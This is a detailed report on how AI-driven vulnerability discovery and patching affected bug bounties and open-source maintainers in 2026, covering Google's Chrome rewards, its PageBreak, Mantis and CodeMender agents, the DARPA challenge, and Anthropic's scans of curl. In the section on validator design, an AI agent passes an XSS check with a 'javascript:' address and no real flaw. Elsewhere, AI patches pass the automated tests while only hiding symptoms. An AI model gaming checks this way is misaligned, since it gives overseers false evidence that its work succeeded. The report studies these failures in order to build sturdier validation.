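On 13 October Google reversed part of the Chrome cuts. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* that Google raised the base reward for memory flaws to $2,000. It now pays up to $20,000 for a controlled write, where the attacker decides what the program writes and where, and up to $8,000 for writes and use-after-free flaws in the renderer.

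These rewards are still far below those of 2025, when a controlled write could earn up to $90,000 in a process without a sandbox and $50,000 in the renderer. Google has left most of the reduction in place for people who can show that a flaw is dangerous but don't build the whole attack.

It also added a $2,000 reward for medium-severity flaws that don't involve memory, and brought back a $2,000 bonus for researchers who write new fuzzers for Chrome. A good fuzzer can keep finding flaws after its author has been paid, so it may be worth more to Google than a report of a single crash.

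Google applied the new amounts to reports filed after 30 April that it had not yet assessed, so some researchers may have been waiting more than five months for a decision. Apparently, researchers whose reports Google had already assessed had to accept the lower amounts.

The cuts may have discouraged people Google wanted to keep, since Wang and colleagues had found that higher rewards in Google's main programme brought in more top-quality findings. Kovacs describes the October changes as focused on complex memory flaws, which is consistent with this explanation.

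The idea of paying for work that is hard for AI ran into a problem the same week. Google had paid the security company XBOW $250,000 for a full exploit chain against Chrome, which its researchers built in six days using an OpenAI model, according to *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit* (Cubbins, 2026). Google had kept that reward high in the spring while cutting rewards for more routine work.

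If AI makes exploit chains easy to build, Google will have to revise its rewards again. But it won't have the same trouble with false reports, because an exploit that takes over a browser in a test is by itself strong evidence of a real vulnerability. Proof is a more durable basis for rewards than difficulty, because even if models get better at producing attacks, a failed attack still won't look successful.

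### Disputes over Android reports

Higher maximum rewards don't help a researcher whose reports Google rejects. In *justafewbugs* (Li-Yates, 2026), an independent researcher describes filing 95 reports with the Android programme over twelve months, about 95% of them with a working proof of concept. Google paid a total of $250 for the reports.

Li-Yates checked the closed reports by extracting the relevant programs from Google's current Pixel software and comparing the functions named in each report. Eight flaws had been fixed exactly where the report said a check was missing. Google had closed all eight as duplicates or "not a vulnerability", without payment or credit. Li-Yates also says Google confirmed another flaw and raised its reward in writing, then reversed the decision three months later without new evidence.

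This is one side of the dispute, and some of the closures may have been correct. Android's rules count a report as a duplicate if Google already knew about the flaw internally, so Google would have fixed the flaw in a genuine duplicate anyway. The reports closed as "not a vulnerability" are harder to explain, though engineers sometimes add a missing check as a precaution.

The researcher can't tell, because Google's internal reports are private. As Google's own tools find more flaws, outsiders will lose more rewards to duplicates they can't see. This affects them like another cut in rewards, since a $7,000 reward with a 10% chance of payment is worth $700 on average.

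### GrapheneOS's claim about Android fixes

GrapheneOS warned in October that Google was "completely overwhelmed" by AI-found vulnerabilities. It had already used those words by mid-July in a longer statement on its forum, where it also blamed layoffs and buyouts at Google.

According to the statement, Google had told phone makers that it would greatly reduce backports, fixes adapted for older versions of Android. For years, Google had backported fixes for critical and high-severity flaws to the three most recent yearly releases. In most cases, it would now backport fixes only for critical flaws that it considered an imminent risk, and only to the two latest releases.

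Flaws reported by outsiders were an exception and would still get fixes under the old policy. If GrapheneOS is right, a high-severity flaw that Google found itself could stay open on a three-year-old version of Android, while the same flaw would be fixed if an outsider had reported it. An outside report can therefore still protect people even if Google's tools would have found the flaw soon afterwards, which is a good reason not to pay too little for routine findings.

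GrapheneOS's releases support part of its account. Google publishes Android security fixes in monthly bulletins. In late 2025 GrapheneOS was offering patches from three bulletins before or around their publication dates. Its release of 30 November 2026 included patches from six, up to May 2027's, according to Releasebot's *GrapheneOS Release Notes* (2026). Many fixes now evidently exist for months before Google's bulletins cover them.

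The delay is in publishing patches that Google had already prepared and getting them onto phones. Google may have chosen a slower schedule to suit manufacturers, so the delay doesn't show that it is overwhelmed. GrapheneOS also competes with the Android versions on other phones and recommends itself as a safer choice.

Google had apparently not answered the claim publicly by early December. Its Chrome team fixed over a thousand flaws in two versions, so it is coping with at least part of the flood, which is some evidence against a general collapse. Android is harder to update, because most phones get their fixes through other manufacturers.

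### Why new prices may suit a browser

Chrome is a single product, so Google can judge every report by whether an attacker can cause harm through Chrome. Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* asks researchers to show that web content or a compromised renderer can reach the faulty code. This applies even to third-party code, such as an image library. In the OSS VRP, whether an attacker could cause harm through a library might depend on programs that Google had never seen.

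Someone who reports a Chrome flaw can often prove it with a web page. Google can open the page in a test copy of the browser, and an automated system called ClusterFuzz can sometimes reproduce the flaw without human help. Google can build and maintain this one system for all Chrome reports. Google gives lower priority to reports based only on reading the code, and may close them.

The OSS VRP covers thousands of repositories, written in different languages and with different assumptions about what an attacker can do. In the MobileCybench study, writing automated probes took 30 hours. Even if each repository needed only that long, 5,000 of them would take one engineer 150,000 hours, or more than 70 years of full-time work.

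Chrome's rules also discourage people from filing an incomplete report just to be first. If someone else sends a working reproducer before Google can triage the incomplete report, the later report gets priority for the reward. The rule wouldn't reduce duplicates much, but it rewards the person whose report Google can use.

Once Google confirms a flaw, its staff can fix it and release an update. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) lists the steps from finding a bug to restarting the browser with the fix installed, and Google controls nearly all of them. Google has automated much of the work, and SecurityWeek quotes the company as saying language models draft fixes for most Chrome vulnerabilities. The volunteers who maintain some open source projects can't count on that help.

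Google also had more room to adjust rewards in Chrome, where it could pay $500 for a basic flaw and $250,000 for a full attack. Many OSS VRP rewards for product vulnerabilities were already small. Cutting a $101 reward would save little money and wouldn't deter someone who files reports for recognition.

These arguments are weaker for the OSS VRP's flagship projects. Go and Angular each have a large codebase, a dedicated team and many users, so Google could plausibly build automatic checks for them as it has for Chrome. But those checks would have to test claims about web security and bad default settings as well as crashes.

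## Google's AI agents that find, prove and patch flaws

Google can confirm flaws in its own web applications by running the attack, as it can with Chrome reports. It does this with PageBreak, an AI agent that has found more than 500 cross-site scripting flaws in those applications.

Cross-site scripting means getting a website to run an attacker's code in a visitor's browser. For example, a search page might repeat whatever the visitor searched for. If the page doesn't clean that text, an attacker can hide a script in a link to the page. When someone follows the link, their browser will run the script as if it came from the site, so the script may be able to read private data or act as the logged-in user.

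### PageBreak

Google began testing PageBreak in November 2025 and has used it fully since January 2026, according to *Googleův PageBreak našel stovky chyb. Každou musel nejdřív dokázat* (Česáková, 2026). An AI agent first looks for a way an attacker might get a script into a page. It passes this hypothesis to a validator, a conventional program that AI did not write. The validator puts prepared JavaScript into the suspect input and checks whether a browser runs it. PageBreak reports the flaw as confirmed only if the script runs.

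An invented explanation can't pass this test. Google says PageBreak raises almost no false alarms for the kinds of flaw its validators cover. The false alarm rate doesn't measure how many flaws PageBreak misses, and PageBreak can't prove other kinds of flaw until someone writes validators for them.

One flaw was in a JavaScript file on apis.google.com. The server copied part of the web address into the file, but the cache, which stores files for reuse, ignored that part when matching requests to stored files. An attacker could therefore request an altered file, which the cache might then deliver to other people. The flaw depended on how the server and cache worked together, so testing the running application was a good way to confirm it.

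Google hasn't published a full list of the affected applications or said how severe the 500 flaws were. Getting a script to run on a page proves that the page has a cross-site scripting flaw, but the harm depends on what the page can access.

*Google 推 AI 系統 PageBreak 自動揪自家應用程式安全漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that PageBreak found only two flaws in applications built with Google's "high-assurance" web frameworks, which are designed to prevent such mistakes. This is some evidence that safer frameworks prevent more trouble than a good search does afterwards, though a count of the applications tested would make it stronger.

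### Scanning infrastructure code

Keverenge reports that other Google agents scan hundreds of millions of lines of infrastructure code and prevent hundreds of vulnerabilities a month. Prevented vulnerabilities are hard for outsiders to evaluate because the faulty code may never have reached a product.

Google Cloud scans repositories with a system called Mantis (Betz and Shah, 2026, *Cloud CISO Perspectives*). It isn't clear whether Keverenge's figures include Mantis, but its design shows how much work it takes to make a scan usable. When Google Cloud tried simple AI scans, fewer than 7% of the findings were real.

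Mantis first summarises each file, then each folder, then the whole repository. A strategist agent uses the summaries to pick out the parts that look risky. Research agents then read the code there, following data from where it enters the program to where it could do harm. Other agents remove duplicates and criticise the remaining findings. Mantis then runs an AI-written exploit in a sandbox before it alerts a developer.

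The 7% figure helps in judging the OSS VRP's problem. Google's own staff got mostly false findings from simple scans, so outsiders who run similar scans and submit every result would probably do no better. Google Cloud runs several more stages of checking before it contacts a developer.

Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, has another system that reads source code. In ten months it produced tens of thousands of findings from tens of millions of lines of code, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*. During an investigation into stolen code, it found more than 100 verified, high-severity flaws in two days. SecurityBrief notes that human experts review the agents' work.

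### Big Sleep

Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, developed Big Sleep to find unknown flaws in software such as open source libraries. It grew out of an experiment called Naptime, which gave a language model a code browser, a debugger and a place to run scripts. The model could read code, identify a possible memory error, write an input to trigger it, and check whether the program crashed. If it didn't, the model could use the debugger to find out why and try again.

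Big Sleep had found its first real-world vulnerability by November 2024. In 2025 it found CVE-2025-6965, a critical flaw in the database library SQLite. According to Google's *A summer of security*, only attackers had known about the flaw, and they might soon have used it. Information from Google's threat intelligence staff helped Big Sleep find it. Joyce, in *Our Big Sleep agent makes a big leap, and other AI news*, called this a very significant step for defenders.

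That is a better result than finding many minor bugs, because someone was apparently preparing to exploit the flaw. But it doesn't show how often Big Sleep succeeds without such a hint, or how many of the possible flaws it identifies are false positives.

### From an OSS-Fuzz crash to a patch

With all these systems, someone still has to fix the flaw. In October 2025 Google announced CodeMender, a DeepMind agent that writes patches, and on 29 July 2026 it connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz. Kilian and Ingram (2026) explain how the two work together in *From Finding to Fixing*.

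OSS-Fuzz starts with a crash, so it already has an input that triggers the bug. It sends the crash details and the relevant source code to CodeMender, which explores several possible causes in parallel. The code that needs fixing is often not on the line that crashes. For example, if one function records the wrong length for a piece of text and another later reads past the end of the text, the program crashes in the second function, but the mistake is in the first.

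CodeMender then writes a patch. It builds the patched program in an isolated environment, confirms that the crash is gone, and runs the project's functional tests to check whether anything else broke. According to Dataconomy, CodeMender can also use differential testing, which compares how the old and new versions behave on the same inputs.

Critique agents review the patch for correctness, security and coding style before a person sees it (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). Google's engineers then read each patch. If they approve it, the system attaches it to the private vulnerability report sent to the project's maintainers, who decide whether to merge it.

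For now, the service covers only memory safety flaws in C and C++ projects. Projects already enrolled in OSS-Fuzz get patches by default but can opt out, and Google promises not to send patches to projects that restrict AI-written code. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many maintainers have received AI-generated patches that took more effort to review than they were worth.

Google didn't say how many patches the combined service had offered or how many of them maintainers had merged or rejected, and it doesn't seem to have published these figures since. DeepMind said in 2025 that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open source projects in six months, but that was before CodeMender was connected to OSS-Fuzz, and DeepMind didn't say how many patches were rejected. Without that number, it is impossible to tell whether the service saves maintainers much time.

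### The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge

The best public evidence on such systems comes from a competition run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Teams built AI systems that had to find and patch flaws in real open source projects without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the final, held in August 2025.

Seven of the 42 teams reached the final. Their systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 versions of projects such as curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in the code, most of them newly written so that the models couldn't have seen the answers in training. A system earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a patch. It lost some of its score if too many submissions were wrong.

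By DARPA's count, the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 25 flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 12 of those.

Zhang, Park and colleagues estimate that fuzzing alone could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The competing systems found 22 that fuzzing missed. Finding some of these required a correctly structured PDF file or compressed data, which random changes to an input almost never produce. A language model can read the code and work out what the file should look like.

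Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The winner, Atlantis, spent about $103,000 (87% of its cloud budget and 59% of its language model budget), or nearly $2,000 per project version. Google can afford this for its important projects, but few volunteers could.

The competition also tested triage by asking the systems to judge 13 reports, eight true and five false, in the format that code scanners use. FuzzingBrain and Buttercup accepted a report only if they had an input that seemed to trigger the flaw, and they had no way to show that a report was false. They made no mistakes, but FuzzingBrain judged only seven reports and Buttercup one. Atlantis used the same approach and wrongly matched two of the false reports to real crashes.

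BugBuster relied mainly on a language model's judgment and judged ten of the 13 reports correctly, while Artiphishell got nine right. Calling every report true would have been correct for eight. Thirteen reports are too few to rank the systems, and models have improved a lot since August 2025. Still, the results fit the pattern in human triage, where it is harder to show that a report is false than that it is true.

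### Why a plausible patch may be wrong

In *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with Agentic AI in OSS-Fuzz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a patching agent called CodeRover-S on 588 flaws that OSS-Fuzz had found. The agent ran each program on the input that crashed it, recorded which functions the program called, and used that record to look for the cause. It then wrote a patch and ran the input again. If the program still crashed, the agent could try another patch.

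CodeRover-S produced a "plausible" patch for 61.1% of the flaws with OpenAI's o3-mini, and for 71.8% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also produced one for 73.3% of another 45 flaws that maintainers hadn't yet fixed, so it wasn't just repeating fixes from the models' training data.

A patch is plausible if it stops the original input from crashing the program. To be correct, it must also prevent every other input from triggering the same flaw and leave the program's proper behaviour unchanged.

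The example of the 300-byte host name shows the difference. A patch could shorten long names to fit the 256 bytes set aside for them. That would stop the overflow, but the program would then try to connect to the wrong host. If an attacker could register the shortened name, the patch would replace one vulnerability with another.

Zhang, Park and colleagues measured how often such things happen. They gave two patching agents the competition's 63 planted flaws, each with an input that triggered it. One was Claude Code, a general coding agent, and the other was a simple agent designed for security patches. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The researchers automatically checked whether each patched program compiled, no longer crashed on the input, and passed its functional tests. Two people then read the patches that passed all three checks.

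| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed the automatic checks | Flaws with a patch that people judged correct | Share that failed human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 33 | 38% |
| Simple security agent | 57 | 31 | 46% |

Some patches hid the symptom. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, for example, an agent might stop the loop after a fixed number of rounds. Other patches fixed one route to the flaw and left another open. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours, which the tests didn't detect. Another removed a line that freed memory, so the program leaked it.

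If the same shares of CodeRover-S's plausible patches were wrong, its best result would fall from 71.8% to between 39% and 45%. This is a rough estimate, because the flaws and models were different. CodeRover-S's definition of plausible also didn't require a patch to pass the project's functional tests, so the true figure could be lower. Maintainers in four projects had merged five of its patches by the time the paper was written, which is encouraging but is little evidence about the rest.

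These results matter for CodeMender because Kilian and Ingram list nearly the same automatic checks: the patch compiles, the crash is gone, and the tests still pass. CodeMender uses newer models and adds critique agents, so its patches are probably better, but Google still had good reason to have its engineers read every one.

The competitors' own patches varied widely in accuracy. About 84% of those from Atlantis were correct, compared with 32% from RoboDuck and 23% from FuzzingBrain. All of Artiphishell's patches were correct, but they addressed a different mix of flaws, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. More accurate systems tended to test each patch against several crashing inputs, fuzz the patched program, or have a language model review the result.

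RoboDuck still finished third, because the rules penalized mistakes lightly. A system that was right only half the time lost about 6% of its score. That error rate would matter much more to maintainers, who would have to read two patches for each one they could use.

### Is Google being inconsistent?

Keverenge finds it amusing that Google spent much of 2026 celebrating AI that finds bugs, then paused part of its bounty because outsiders were sending too many AI-generated reports. Google revealed PageBreak on 24 September, a week before the pause, and complained in the same announcement that security teams were overwhelmed by AI slop.

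Google's best answer is that its agents and the people who flooded the OSS VRP did different jobs. PageBreak has to run an attack successfully before it reports a flaw. Mantis removes duplicates before developers see them, whereas people outside Google can't see one another's private reports. Google also has to fix the flaws it finds in its own products, while outside reporters can leave that work to the recipient.

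Google says it makes scanning and fixing part of releasing a product, and budgets for the staff, computing and model use they require. If a Google team runs a careless scan, Google has to sort the results itself, whereas a bounty hunter would leave that work to whoever receives the reports.

This answer justifies asking more of outsiders, but it doesn't fully justify the pause. Google stopped accepting all new product vulnerability reports, including those with proof as good as PageBreak's. It turned away even a person who had found a path traversal flaw in Angular's tools by hand and could demonstrate it in a minute.

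Some outsiders can clearly meet a high standard with AI, even in a large automated search. brutecat's *Hacking Google with A.I. for $500,000* describes how an independent researcher earned $500,000 in bounties by using AI to test about 1,500 of Google's APIs, the interfaces that programs use to communicate with its services. The flaws were in Google's services, not its open source libraries, so Google could check them on its own systems.

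The comparison with PageBreak is also slightly too favorable to Google, because web applications and Chrome are both easier to test than libraries. Google hasn't shown that its agents can reliably tell which flaws in its thousands of open source repositories an attacker could reach.

### Holding outsiders to the same standard

Google had already moved in this direction with its March proof rule for memory corruption. In principle, it could write similar tests for other flaws. To test a claim of path traversal, for example, it could put a file with a random code outside the permitted folder and accept the report automatically if the submitted attack returned the code.

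Such tests need careful design, because models look for shortcuts. In the talk *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Dolan-Gavitt (2025) described a validator for cross-site scripting that did not check what kind of address the agent had supplied. The agent gave it an address beginning with "javascript:", which makes a browser run the code that follows, so the script ran without showing any flaw in the website.

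Dolan-Gavitt recommends secret random codes because a model can hardly guess them. A test that requires the contents of a well-known system file is weaker, since the model may be able to invent them convincingly. But a stricter test rejects more real flaws. If an agent has to supply a script that can read any file on the server, it will fail when the flaw exposes only some files.

Google would therefore have to run the tests itself, on its own copy of the software. A video, a log or the reporter's test program wouldn't be enough, as the fabricated HTTP/3 report to curl showed. Google would also need a different setup for many of its projects. PageBreak was easier to build because Google keeps its code in one huge repository and already had the systems to scan it. Google reportedly thinks a small company would find this hard to copy.

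Outsiders can get some of the tools. Google has published the core of Mantis, and Google Cloud sells a version of CodeMender that checks suspected flaws with working exploits before fixing them. A serious researcher could use these to discard false findings before filing a report. But the researcher would have to cover the cost, and may still get no reward if someone else has already reported the flaw. People who file careless reports have little reason to pay for such checks.

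Proof wouldn't remove duplicate reports either, and grouping them automatically can mistake different bugs for one. In the DARPA competition, some systems treated five separate memory errors in one function as the same bug.

### Who pays to review a patch

When Google sends patches to open source projects, it is an outsider whose work volunteers have to check. For now, Google's engineers do much of the checking first. Kilian and Ingram call this review a temporary measure during the beta phase, so maintainers may eventually be the first people to read CodeMender's patches.

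Whether that helps them depends on how often the patches are right. Suppose a maintainer needs two hours to write a fix but only half an hour to review one. If 84% of patches are correct, as Atlantis's were, each patch saves the maintainer about 70 minutes on average. If only 32% are correct, it saves about 8 minutes. This assumes the maintainer spots every wrong patch. Merging a wrong one is worse than having no patch, because people will think the flaw is fixed.

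Review may also take longer than half an hour. Maintainers can't judge a patch until they understand the bug, and understanding it is often most of the work of fixing it.

In the study of the DARPA competition, the two agents used about $341 worth of model time to write their patches, and people spent two working weeks checking them. At the $72 an hour that Contrast Security assumed, the checking would cost about $5,800, or 17 times as much as writing the patches. The researchers were probably more thorough than a busy maintainer would be, but a less thorough reviewer would have missed more of the wrong patches.

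Google could keep paying its engineers to review patches after the beta phase, or pay maintainers for the time they spend reviewing them. When Google scans its own products, it also pays for the work that results, and either option would extend that arrangement to open source. If Google does neither, volunteers will get fewer false reports from OSS-Fuzz than from strangers with chatbots, but they will still have more code to review.

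## Anthropic's scans of open source code

In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched other people's open source code for new flaws and reported them to the maintainers. Unlike an anonymous bounty hunter, Anthropic didn't want a reward and could afford to have experts check its findings before reporting them. Google's patching agent, CodeMender, instead starts from a crash that OSS-Fuzz has already found.

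In April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to fix flaws in that software before attackers had similar tools. It had not released the model to the public because it had no safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open source projects.

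Some of the flaws were very serious. The model found one in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and built an attack that exploits it to forge certificates. This would let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The flaw now has a patch.

### How Anthropic checks its findings

Anthropic calls every distinct crash or suspected flaw a candidate. It has hired six outside security firms to check candidates, starting with those that look most serious. A firm tries to reproduce each candidate, decides whether it is real and rates its severity. Anthropic or the firm then checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the maintainers.

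By 22 May the model had produced 23,019 candidates and rated 6,202 of them high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6% of the assessed findings to be valid and agreed with the high or critical rating for 62.4%, so about 28% were real but less severe than the model had rated them.

According to Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates of all severities by 2 November and confirmed 94.2% as valid. curl confirms about one report in six as a vulnerability, but Anthropic's definition of valid is much broader. It includes real bugs that somebody has already reported, and bugs that the maintainers probably won't fix because attackers can't normally reach the code or the project doesn't try to defend against that kind of attack. Many bounty programmes would reject both.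 Anthropic says it has to rely on the firms' judgment because it learns the maintainers' view only after sending the report.

The 94.2% also covers only the candidates that a firm reviewed. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without this review, and it warns on its dashboard that these may include false positives. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

### Far more flaws found than fixed

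Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the dashboard's totals for May, which makes it possible to see how they changed.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

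Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 150 findings a week, and maintainers patched about 23 a week. The number of reported findings without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic was probably missing some fixes that projects had released without announcing them. Anthropic was also still early in the 90 days it normally allows before publishing a flaw, so it expected many more patches soon.

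The November figures are a rough test of that last reason. Maintainers had received the first 1,596 reports more than five months earlier. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. The real share is probably lower, because some patches must have been for later reports. Still, Anthropic may have missed some fixes, and some of the 1,596 may have been duplicates.

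Anthropic found many duplicates among its own reports. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), three of the November totals were lower than October's because the company had stopped counting duplicates. Unlike separate bounty hunters, Anthropic could see all of these reports before it sent them.

The outside firms also have a long queue. In November, more than 28,000 candidates, not counting findings that went directly to maintainers, still had no review. At the average pace since April, the firms would need more than two years to review the candidates, even if Anthropic found nothing new. Projects will patch some of the flaws before then. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found 18 that projects had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them.

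Organisations with paid engineers fixed flaws much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model, nearly three times as many fixes as Anthropic knew of by 22 May across all 281 projects it had contacted. Anthropic also reports that companies using another of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, on their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It says open source fixes take longer largely because they usually depend on volunteers.

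### Doubts about the figures

The security writer Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the small number of patches. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he wrote, "There's something fishy about the data that I don't understand," and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

Anthropic can't responsibly publish details of flaws that nobody has fixed, so it publishes a hash of each finding, a string of characters that works like a fingerprint. When it later releases the details, anyone can check that they produce the same hash. A match shows that Anthropic hasn't rewritten the finding since it published the hash, but not that the finding was important or even correct.

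Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. He examined this public ledger about five months into the project and couldn't reconcile it with the dashboard, which reported 421 patched findings while the ledger showed 202. He also questioned the high rate of valid findings because the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones. That comparison is fairly weak evidence of false reports, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and creates a new one.

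His comparison of severity ratings is more informative. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% high or critical. Part of the gap could come from Anthropic giving priority to reporting findings that look serious, which makes those Claude overrated more likely to reach maintainers than those it underrated. But maintainers still have to correct the inflated ratings, whatever the cause.

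### The first scan of curl

Anthropic offered open source projects access to the model through the Linux Foundation and Alpha-Omega. Stenberg signed up on curl's behalf, waited weeks, and then accepted an offer to have someone else run the scan. The report arrived on 6 May, covered 178,000 lines of code, and listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities".

curl's security team spent several hours on the five. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a vulnerability that the team rated low. The report also described about twenty bugs that it didn't present as vulnerabilities. Stenberg found these very well explained, with hardly any false positives.

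The report was mostly accurate about bugs, but most of the vulnerabilities it called "confirmed" were not vulnerabilities. "Confirmed" meant that the model had checked the source code again, while curl's team also considered the documentation's guarantees to users.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been mainly marketing, since he saw no sign that it was much better than earlier AI tools. Those tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. He acknowledged that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the earlier tools had already found the easier bugs.

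In late August Stenberg posted that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security were finding no more flaws in curl. The security company AISLE then ran its own system and had submitted 29 reports by the next day. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) says the reports led to six CVEs. AISLE sells a competing product, but Stenberg's posts support its account of the timing. It appears to be weak evidence that code has no more vulnerabilities when one tool stops finding them.

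### A serious flaw in September

Three weeks later, Anthropic did find a high-severity flaw in curl's HTTP/2 uploads, using a new service called OSS Scanner. Anthropic researcher Luna Tong reported it on 15 September.

The attack begins when a program uses curl to upload data to a malicious server. The server pauses the upload, sends part of a reply and cancels the transfer. curl ends the transfer but mistakenly keeps a pointer (a stored memory address) to the transfer's record. The program then releases the memory that holds the record. As curl shuts down, it sets aside memory for data from the server and may get the same memory back. If it does, the server's data overwrites the record, including the address of a function that curl is about to run. An attacker who controls that address can make curl run the attacker's code.

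This is very hard to do in practice because the upload has to be about 135 kilobytes, the attacker has only about 23 bytes to work with, and the memory has to be arranged in a way that differs between systems. The report came with a complete test environment that reproduced the attack, and in *A UAF turned RCE* (2026), the curl developer Stenberg called both the report and the environment "awesome". The environment made even this complicated flaw quick to check, and the team confirmed it within hours.

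The May report had found no memory safety vulnerabilities in curl. If the mistake was in the code by then, the first scan missed the most important flaw in curl.

### How OSS Scanner works

OSS Scanner is free for eligible open source projects. It uses Mythos and other Claude models, according to *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026). A maintainer enrols a project by proposing a change to Anthropic's public list on GitHub. Anthropic then scans the code periodically on its own computers and sends the maintainers any findings, with reproducers and often patches. Stenberg says the idea comes from OSS-Fuzz.

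The maintainers are responsible for verifying the reports and fixes (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Launches Free AI Security Scans for Open Source*). When reports come through the six security firms, by contrast, somebody outside the project reproduces the flaw before the maintainers hear about it.

Max Dymond, one of curl's maintainers, enrolled the project at the end of October. Early on 5 November, curl received an automated email with the subject "Disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl". The scanner had rated one medium severity and 44 low, and listed 23 ordinary bugs separately.

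### What curl made of the 45 findings

By 18 November the maintainers had reached an initial verdict on all 45. The table compares the results, from *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), with Stenberg's figures for other reports in 2026. He gave the comparison figure for confirmed vulnerabilities in April.

| Verdict | OSS Scanner findings | Other reports in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 (11.1%) | About 15% |
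| Ordinary bug | 36 (80%) | About 43% |
| Neither | 4 (8.9%) | About 42% |

Of the scanner's 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem, which is close to the rate at which Anthropic's security firms confirm findings. Less than 60% of ordinary reports to curl do. But only five of the 45 were vulnerabilities, and the maintainers rated all five low severity, including the one the scanner had rated medium.

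The two rates can both be accurate because they measure different things. Anthropic's dashboard counts a real bug as valid even if it falls outside the project's threat model, so most of the 36 ordinary bugs would probably qualify. curl's rate counts only bugs that could plausibly harm somebody.

curl had also recently become stricter. It now treats very unlikely problems as ordinary bugs more often than it used to, so some of the 36 might have been low-severity vulnerabilities a year earlier. If five of them had been, the confirmed rate would have been 22%, above curl's April average. The 11% is therefore not good evidence that OSS Scanner is worse than other reporters at finding vulnerabilities. Even with those five, however, more than two thirds of its claimed vulnerabilities would have been ordinary bugs.

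Three of the remaining four findings were not bugs. The fourth was more dangerous, because its proposed fix would have replaced correct code in curl with code that created the reported vulnerability.

### The work that was left for people

The scanner searched the code, wrote the reports and supplied the reproducers, but the maintainers still had a lot to do, starting with filing the findings. The findings arrived in one archive, while curl's new policy requires a separate public issue for each minor vulnerability. Stenberg created the issues with a script and a lot of manual work, and spread them over several days so his colleagues wouldn't get them all at once. Anthropic could probably automate the filing for each project.

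Deciding which findings were security problems was harder to delegate. Stenberg says AI-generated findings tend to be theoretical, meaning no user has run into the problem. To judge one, a maintainer needs to know what curl's documentation promises and how people use the software.

More information about curl's past decisions might help. The May scan used curl's list of published vulnerabilities to look for similar mistakes elsewhere, but that list contains only reports that curl accepted. curl also publishes the reports it rejects, along with the discussion. Elastic's triage system improved when its developers added the company's past acceptance rates. Anthropic could similarly give OSS Scanner curl's past decisions, although those made before curl raised its standard would be a less reliable guide.

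The label matters because maintainers use it to decide what to read first. Within two weeks, they had assessed all 45 findings labelled as vulnerabilities, while also handling reports from other people, but hadn't analysed any of the 23 labelled as ordinary bugs. The scanner had mislabelled 36 of the 45, and those could have waited too if it had labelled them correctly.

Many findings came with patches. A few of the patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often somebody had to read a very long report and write the fix. When Stenberg published his results, eleven of the reported bugs were still open, so the maintainers had dealt with about thirty in less than two weeks. They also had to review those changes and write advisories for the five vulnerabilities.

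Assessing the findings of a free scan can be expensive for the project that receives them. If curl spent four hours on each of the 45 findings, the batch took 180 hours. At $72 an hour, the wage that Contrast Security assumed, that is about $13,000, or $2,600 for each vulnerability. curl's old bounty paid $500 for a low-severity flaw. This rough estimate may be too pessimistic, since good reproducers may have made the reports much quicker to assess and curl also learned about 36 other bugs. But even at one hour per finding, the assessments would have cost about $650 per vulnerability.

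### Is it better not to look?

The main defence of this scanning is that attackers can do it too. Anthropic argued in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, and that defenders should use the time before then to fix their code. Stenberg was unimpressed by the first scan, but he similarly wrote that a project that doesn't use AI tools leaves attackers the time and opportunity to find what it missed. He also thinks that if curl hadn't asked for the November scan, other people would probably have found the same flaws and reported them separately.

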